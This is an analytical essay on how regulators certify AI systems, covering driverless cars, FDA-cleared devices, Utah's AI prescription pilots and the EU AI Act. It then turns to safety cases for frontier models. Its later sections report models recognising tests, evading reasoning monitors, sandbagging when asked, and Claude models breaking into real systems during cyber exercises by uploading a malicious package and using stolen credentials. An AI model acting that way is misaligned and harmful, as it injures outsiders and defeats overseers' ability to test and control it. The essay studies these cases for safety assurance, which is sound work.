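Governments have not settled on one way to approve driverless cars. US federal safety rules have traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The EU has required approval of fully automated vehicles since 2022, and its rules suggest an example target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 30 million hours without a death. At 25 miles an hour, that is 750 million miles, nearly three times the distance Waymo's driverless cars have covered.

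Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) note in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* that the first technical standards on AI and safety all require an assurance argument, their term for a safety case. The standards include UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800, an international one for AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 requires a company to argue that its vehicle is acceptably safe and to let an independent assessor look for gaps in the argument, but it does not require any particular crash rate.

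Test results still matter to the safety argument, as does what happens after release. Locherer and colleagues distinguish ordinary performance measures, such as the share of people a detector finds, from safety performance indicators, which show whether a claim in the safety argument is still true. Their example is an alarm that goes off if the system misses a person in five successive camera frames. At ten frames a second, that is half a second, during which a car going 30 miles an hour travels 22 feet.

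If a detector misses a person in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, it will miss the person in five consecutive frames only once in 100,000 five-frame sequences. But someone in dark clothing at night may be invisible in all five frames, so the real rate could be far higher. An assessor cannot determine from an average detection rate whether the misses are independent, whereas the indicator measures the dangerous event directly.

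Waymo published its safety-case framework in 2023. Its overall claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and it sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's design, how it drives, or how the service is run. Before a release, the company predicts the remaining risk from simulation, track tests and earlier driving. After the release, it compares the prediction with what happens on the road. That seems a sensible way to use evidence that arrives gradually. But the company's own staff decide whether a risk is unreasonable, and outsiders see the framework but not the full evidence for each release.

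Locherer and colleagues write that notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess products for the EU market, have no accepted systematic method for assessing AI safety components, and that there may be too few of these bodies. Demand for their assessments will grow from 20 January 2027, when the EU's Machinery Regulation starts requiring them to assess machine-learning components that perform safety functions in industrial machines.

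### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most through a route called 510(k). The developer must show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, meaning that it has the same purpose and is at least as safe and effective. This may require a clinical study, but a test on stored images is often enough. New kinds of device with moderate risk, such as IDx-DR in 2018, go through a route called De Novo, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval.

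For diagnostic software, the most important evidence is usually a comparison of its outputs with a reference standard. The FDA does not generally require anyone to be able to follow the model's reasoning. An error rate alone is not enough, however, because the developer must also describe the software, analyse its hazards, manage quality and write instructions for users. This additional evidence mostly supports the performance result, whereas aviation certifiers rely on the development process because no feasible test could replace it.

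The studies that regulators accept are often weak. Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford University examined the public summaries for 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, which use existing data. None of the 54 devices that Wu and colleagues considered high-risk had a prospective study, in which researchers plan the test before collecting the data.

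In 2024, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues reviewed 521 authorisations and found prospective evidence for 148, including randomised trials for 22. They found no published clinical validation for 226. The two reviews classified studies differently, so the higher share of prospective studies in the later review may not reflect progress. In both reviews, most devices lacked the kind of evidence that IDx-DR had.

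A retrospective study may be adequate if a program only measures the size of an organ on a scan. It is much less informative when, as in breast screening, the benefit depends on what doctors do with the output. The FDA can accept either retrospective or prospective studies, so hospitals have to find out which kind supports the program they use.

The FDA also regulates software that changes after approval. A developer can include a predetermined change control plan in its first application, describing future changes, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can release those changes without applying again. For example, the makers of a retinal screener could plan to support a new camera and promise to release the update only if sensitivity on a fresh set of photographs stayed above 85%.

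A changed program has no track record of its own, so the developer and the FDA agree in advance on the standard the new version must meet. Repeated testing can undermine this approach. Suppose a developer trains 20 new versions, each slightly too inaccurate and each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The FDA therefore asks developers to explain how they will manage their test data and keep them separate from the data used for retraining.

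### AI prescriptions for acne in Utah

On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to new patients. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. The system chooses from approved courses of treatment, all of them applied to the skin, and does not treat severe acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of how physicians' involvement will change:

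| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes, and a physician later reviews every case, at least weekly |
| 3 | No stated limit | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation |

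ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the reviews slightly differently, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly reviews in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval and must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. On the company's schedule, the third stage cannot begin before late December 2026.

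By the rule of three, finding no serious adverse events in 100 patients would rule out a rate above 3%, and finding none in 500 would rule out a rate above 0.6%, both with 95% confidence. The next table shows how likely a system with a given rate of serious harm would be to pass.

| True rate of serious harm | Chance of none in 100 patients | Chance of none in 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
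| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% |

The second stage would therefore almost certainly expose a system that seriously harmed one patient in 100, but would more likely than not pass one that harmed one in 1,000. If that second system then treated 100,000 people, it would seriously harm about 100 of them. The first stage provides even less evidence about harm than the table suggests, because physicians should stop a dangerous prescription before the patient receives it.

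The first 100 cases are more useful for measuring agreement, but still not precise. If physicians would agree with 93% of the system's prescriptions in the long run, the system has about a 29% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. ASCO AI in Oncology reports the company's figure of more than 96% agreement in real cases. A system with a true rate of exactly 96% would fall short of 95 about one time in five. With 500 cases, the 93% system would pass only about 4% of the time.

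Physician agreement is also an imperfect test of whether an AI's prescription is correct. Physicians asked to approve a prescription may accept one they would not have written. They could write their own first and then compare the two, which would take longer but give stronger evidence. A 95% agreement target also counts every disagreement equally, whether the physician would have preferred another cream or thought the rash wasn't acne.

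In the third stage, sampling will find few rare mistakes. If the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one is dangerous, a 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including it. Reviewing every reported side effect should catch more, as long as patients report them.

The pilot is defensible despite these limits. A patient can stop using a cream that irritates the skin, and the short list of treatments, like the guards described earlier, prevents the system from prescribing anything stronger. The pilot also resembles bootstrapping, since most of the initial confidence comes from what doctors already know about the treatments. A similar trial of a system that chose chemotherapy doses would have no such basis for confidence.

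The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with the company relaxes certain state rules for 12 months but explicitly does not endorse or approve the technology. The company cannot use its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm. Federal law still applies, and the law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

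In an earlier and more controversial Utah pilot, Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The company says its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Clinicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI could act alone. If all 250 were correct, that would rule out an error rate above 1.2% for the class. Counting each class separately is a good precaution, because a system that handles blood pressure drugs well could still make mistakes with antidepressants.

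In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the Doctronic pilot. They wanted it suspended immediately, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The board argued that each refill is an occasion to reassess the patient, and that people who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). A high rate of agreement does not answer this objection, because a physician who sees only a renewal request may agree that it is safe but might have changed the treatment after seeing the patient.

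### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies one set of requirements to high-risk AI systems in many fields. Developers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and give users clear instructions. They must also make sure people can oversee the system and that it is accurate, robust and secure.

The Act requires a system's accuracy to be "appropriate" for its purpose but sets no minimum. The developer has to state the level of accuracy in the instructions, along with how it was measured. A hiring program could therefore have a higher error rate than a medical one and still comply. But a low error rate would not excuse a developer that kept no documentation or provided no means of oversight.

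Human oversight means that the person in charge can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also calls for overseers to be aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice. Awareness may not be enough, since the radiologists reading chest X-rays accepted many of the AI's mistakes. A developer who relies on oversight to control a risk should therefore measure how often overseers catch mistakes.

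Companies can't yet look up what counts as appropriate accuracy. They will be able to show compliance by following official European standards, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that these bodies have since published a standard on quality management and are still developing the others for high-risk systems. A quality management standard can guide how a company organises its work, but it doesn't set an acceptable error rate for the company's product.

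The EU cited this delay when it postponed the high-risk requirements in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU gained time without fixing that problem.

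The strictness of checks will also vary. For most Annex III uses, developers may assess their own compliance. When a notified body does the assessment, it can inspect the training data, ask for more evidence or tests, and in some cases examine the model itself. It could then look for problems such as the hospital markers in chest X-rays.

### Why the sectors differ

Much of the difference comes from how rare failures must be and how quickly developers can collect cases. The example targets below measure different things, but they show which ones testing can confirm.

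| System | Example target | Evidence needed for 95% confidence | Available before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft system | One catastrophic failure in a billion hours | 3 billion clean hours | No |
| Driverless car | One death in 10 million hours | 30 million hours without a death | No |
| Reactor protection software | One failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 clean simulated demands | Yes, if the simulator is realistic |
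| Retinal screening | At least three in four diseased patients detected | IDx-DR's trial, with 25 misses among 198 patients, was enough | Yes |

Aviation regulators have to rely on evidence about design, because they could never approve a new airliner on test results alone. The FDA has a choice, because a trial of a diagnostic program can finish within months. Medical regulators could demand more evidence about how developers build their models, but they need it less where a good trial is available. That argument is weaker for devices approved on retrospective data, since many of their makers could have run a prospective study.

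Whether people can reverse a mistake also matters. Later screening can often catch a missed eye disease, but nobody can reverse a crash, so engineers have to prevent it or limit the damage. In medicine, too, a wrong radiation dose can do permanent harm before anyone has seen enough cases to notice a pattern.

In medicine and driving, regulators can also compare AI with human performance. Doctors miss cases and drivers crash, so an imperfect system can still be an improvement. Software that shuts down a reactor is usually an alternative to other protection equipment that is already very reliable, so a success rate that would be impressive in a clinic would be too low to be useful.

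Whether a system looks acceptable can depend on what it is compared with. Nolla Health presents its app as a way to reach people who face long waits or high costs, and compared with no treatment, even a moderately accurate system may help. Utah's medical board compared automatic renewals with a doctor who reassesses the patient each time. Without automatic renewals, some patients would see that doctor and others would run out of medicine, so a regulator needs to know how many are in each group before it can decide what error rate is acceptable.

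## Can general-purpose AI be trusted on tests or safety arguments?

IDx-DR looks for one disease in one kind of photograph. A general-purpose model may draft contracts, advise patients and run commands on a company's computers. Its developer can't list every kind of case it will handle or every way it could do harm, which complicates both testing it and writing a safety case for it.

### No fixed job to test

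People keep finding new uses for these models, so a test sample may not resemble future use. Developers also tend to test on hard cases, because good models rarely fail on easy ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, includes benchmarks built from conversations that earlier models handled badly. As with *Humanity's First Exam*, the error rates on these benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use.

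Some people also try to make the model fail. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 330 attempts, and an 88% chance in 1,000. Unlike retinopathy, which doesn't adapt to the software that screens for it, attackers can improve these odds by learning from each attempt and reusing whatever works.

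Models also change quickly, so a track record soon describes an old version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

The harms that worry developers most may never have happened. Nobody has a set of past cases in which an AI model helped someone start a pandemic, so testers measure related things, such as how well a model answers biology questions or whether it will help people evade biosecurity screening. Estimating the chance of a pandemic from those results requires an argument that can't be checked against past cases.

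A safety argument for a general-purpose model is also hard to write. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context". That context was narrow for the three clinics that wanted to use IDx-DR, but for a general-purpose model it is most of what people do with computers. Rushby's standard would also require evidence that the list of hazards was complete.

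### When a model recognises a test

Tests are a poor way to find out how an AI model usually behaves if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, much as drivers may slow down near a parked police car. Researchers call the ability to detect a test evaluation awareness.

Models' ability to recognise tests became a prominent issue in October 2025, when Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and sometimes told the testers so. Anthropic also found that suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test made the model misbehave more often in some cases, which suggested that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

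Newer models show more signs of recognising when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. The safety lab Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was reasoning at high effort, according to Forkast. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both findings. The new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. An unchanged score is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model recognises more of the tests.

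A model that recognises a test may not behave any differently. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI separates "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it, from "oversight gaming", in which it also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. Only oversight gaming makes a test score misleading. But OpenAI measures metagaming from what the model writes, so it could miss a model that recognises a test without writing about it.

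Suppose a model completes 3,000 test tasks without a dangerous action. By the rule of three, that would normally rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000. If the model shows awareness of being tested in 41.1% of the tasks and the tester discards those, the remaining 1,767 can still rule out a rate above about 1 in 590, which is a tolerable loss of precision. But if the model recognised all 3,000 tests and mentioned it in only 41.1% of them, the tester might learn nothing from the remaining tasks about how the model behaves outside testing. The tester can't tell which is the case from the model's written reasoning alone.

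### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Anthropic had the opposite problem, with its models treating the real world as a test. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a secret on a fictional target's machine. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and the connection was open.

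In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

The testers had assumed the environment was isolated. In an assurance case, this assumption would have been a subclaim needing its own evidence, and checking the network connection would have shown it was false.

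In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude wrote. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence, without the rest of the exercise, the copies were much more likely to judge the system real. The researchers also reran the incident from various points with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

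Another model, which Anthropic uses only for research, stopped its attack in the original run after identifying its surroundings as real, but it continued in most of the reruns. Someone who saw only the original run would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the model usually behaves.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they were right. The result therefore can't show whether they would have avoided harmful actions on the real internet. Running the test there would answer that question, but it would put outsiders at risk.

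Nothing in Anthropic's tests before release pointed to misconduct this serious. None of the tests included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one, but says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents, which involved seven runs. That low count isn't reassuring, because most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack a real system. To estimate how often models misbehave when they get that opportunity, Anthropic would need to count the runs that offered one. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident because it left out some runs that also had internet access.

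### Three arguments for safety

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four main ways a developer could argue that an advanced model is safe. The first three are that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it or its users from causing one, and that it is trustworthy enough not to cause one even though it could. The fourth, for much more powerful systems, is to rely on the judgement of AI advisers that people have good reason to trust.

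**Inability** is the closest to ordinary testing. It avoids the problem of the operational profile, because a model that cannot design a working cyberattack under the most favourable conditions will not do so in ordinary use either. The developer has to show that the conditions were favourable, with good tools, plenty of attempts and no refusals hiding what the model can do. One success disproves inability, but even a hundred failures do not prove it if the testers used poor prompts.

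A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, the model could escape detection. A low score from such a model therefore needs more supporting evidence than it once did, although this result doesn't mean the model sandbags without being asked.

The argument that a model is too weak to do damage also stops holding as models improve. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI can no longer make that argument for this model.

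**Safeguards** can make up for dangerous abilities, and testing them means trying to defeat them. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, shows why outsiders should test each layer separately. SecureBio tested the model with different combinations of safeguards. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused in similar circumstances. The variants with full production safeguards refused every time, so testing only the complete system would not have revealed that nearly all the protection against these requests came from the classifiers.

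OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. But developers who fix a model after seeing a test may fix only the behaviour it measures. Testing the variant on requests OpenAI had never seen would give better evidence of whether the fix was general.

Safeguards against the model itself need a different test, in which researchers tell the model to cause harm and see whether monitors catch it. The test therefore doesn't depend on the model meaning well. GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when researchers asked it to do sabotage tasks. When Anthropic ran its own monitors on the transcripts of its incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. However, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

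**Good dispositions** are the hardest to demonstrate, because a model with evaluation awareness may behave well only when it recognises a test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would do serious damage if it had the opportunity. Suppose half of dangerous models would recognise every test and behave well in it, and the tests would catch 95% of the rest. A model that passes still has about a 5.5% chance of being dangerous. More tests of the same kind could never reduce that below about 5.3%, because they would never catch the models that recognise them. If no model could recognise a test, the same pass would reduce the chance to about 0.6%.

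Getting below that limit requires another kind of evidence, such as an understanding of how training shapes a model or a way of reading its internal activity. Anthropic analyzed the model's internal activity in the Mythos 5 incident, and the analysis "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than that state showed. This evidence is useful to an investigator but too weak to base a safety case on.

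### What developers have adopted

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". If a model reaches "Critical" capability, the company must also have safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework therefore requires something like a safety argument, but the people who judge it work for the company that wants to release the model.

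On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases and a series of reviews that a model must pass before staff use it and again before release. OpenAI no longer gives models live internet access during frontier training, and it has its strongest models continually test the containment. It also says that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which an inspector could check by timing it, unlike "sufficiently minimized".

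Full published cases are still rare. One early attempt is Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4, published in October 2025, about five months after the model's release. The report combined all three arguments. Anthropic thought the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals, had limited ability to carry out hidden plans, and worked under monitoring that would make sabotage difficult. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion but not with all the reasoning. The case covered only Claude Opus 4, so the later incidents don't refute it, but they do show that Anthropic's tests of its later models could overlook serious misconduct.

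The system card for GPT-6 Astra contains much of the argument for releasing the model, though it isn't a safety case either. OpenAI accepts that Astra has dangerous abilities and relies on safeguards, monitoring and better alignment. One important piece of evidence is a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

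The fall in flags may partly reflect a fall in detection, because the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If monitors caught 80% of Sol's misconduct and only 40% of Astra's, the same fall in flags would appear even if the two models behaved equally badly. There is some evidence against this explanation, since the card, according to Forkast, also reports that monitors that see only a model's actions did better on Astra than on Sol. A full safety case would have to state which kind of monitor produced the flags and estimate how much each kind missed.

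Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". That is correct, but it leaves the reader to decide how much weight to give the good results. A safety case is meant to make the developer answer that question and argue for the answer.

### Should development wait for a safety case?

Many people in the AI industry now want to slow, or "pace", the development of the most capable models. One proposal would require a company to convince outside auditors, before deploying a model, that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors were not convinced, the company would have to stop development until it had dealt with their concerns.

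Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, supports slowing down but opposes using safety cases to set the pace. Even a perfect test of whether a deployment would cause direct harm would not be enough, Westover argues, because thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the methods for building it, even if the company never deployed it. A company that waits until a model is nearly dangerous may also be unable to stop in time, or may leave too little time for an international agreement.

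More fundamentally, Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies would then carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

Westover also warns that the policy could stop development for too long. Without an agreed standard of proof, the rule could be either too weak or too strict. Auditors would approve nothing if they demanded the standard of evidence used in aviation, but might approve everything if they accepted a company's best efforts.

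As a temporary measure, Westover would prefer limits that don't depend on judging a model's safety, such as a six-month wait before companies can use a new model for AI research, or a cap on the computing power they devote to that research. These limits would be easier to write into law and would give time to develop a science of risk assessment, but they would delay a safe model as long as a dangerous one.

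Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that the engineering methods behind safety cases can yet be applied to highly capable AI. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. A boundary that is too narrow leaves out risks they are responsible for, while one that is too wide makes them answer for things they can't control. They then specify the conditions in which the system will operate and what people will use it for. Long argues that, for an advanced AI system, these steps soon raise unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

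The Mythos 5 incident illustrates the worry about boundaries. The system was supposed to consist of a model and a sealed practice network. Within hours, the model had added a disposable email account, a package on a public repository and strangers' computers in pursuit of its task. Engineers could have prevented this with ordinary network isolation, so the incident doesn't prove that the science has to come first. But an agent whose job is to use the internet can't be isolated from it.

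Supporters of safety cases concede much of this. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It proposes starting with partial guidelines and improving them as it learns. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had likewise recommended that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, support research on them and help outside reviewers develop. On enforcing future rules, it recommended only that governments consider using safety cases. OpenAI's proposal also meets part of Westover's first objection, since it would require documentation before training continues as well as before deployment.

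This is a good reason to write safety cases, but a weaker reason to make them the only restraint on development, because a safety case can help find mistakes long before it is good enough to show that none remain. The two sides mostly disagree about what should happen until then. A rule based on safety cases works only if someone is independent and powerful enough to stop a company whose best argument is still unconvincing.

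### Can outsiders check the argument?

An auditor first has to know which system the evidence describes, because a company could change a model and keep its name. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026) that no outsider can currently confirm that the model in a safety report is the one people are using, or that the published test transcripts are complete.

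Tang proposes that each released version of a model carry a hash, a short code computed from its contents that changes if they change. The developer would run the safety tests on protected hardware that permanently records every input and output. The developer would also deposit a copy of the model with a third party, who would release it at an agreed time, such as when public models had overtaken it on every risk of concern. Until then, cryptographic proofs could show, without revealing the model, that it had produced a particular output.

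The hash would also have to cover the safeguards, because SecureBio's variants of GPT-6.2 Astra all had the same underlying model but behaved very differently. Tang's scheme would also establish only that the record was genuine, and even a complete, genuine record of 3,000 tests is weak evidence if the model recognised them all.

Auditors also need time. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. It had time to find a serious weakness and see OpenAI respond, but only a week to examine the updated versions.

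Investigators with access to a company's staff and internal records can look for what a test of the model would never reveal. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents for at least eight weeks, with access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

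OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. These limits matter most when the assessors find nothing wrong, because readers can't judge how much to trust a clean report without knowing what the assessors were not allowed to see.
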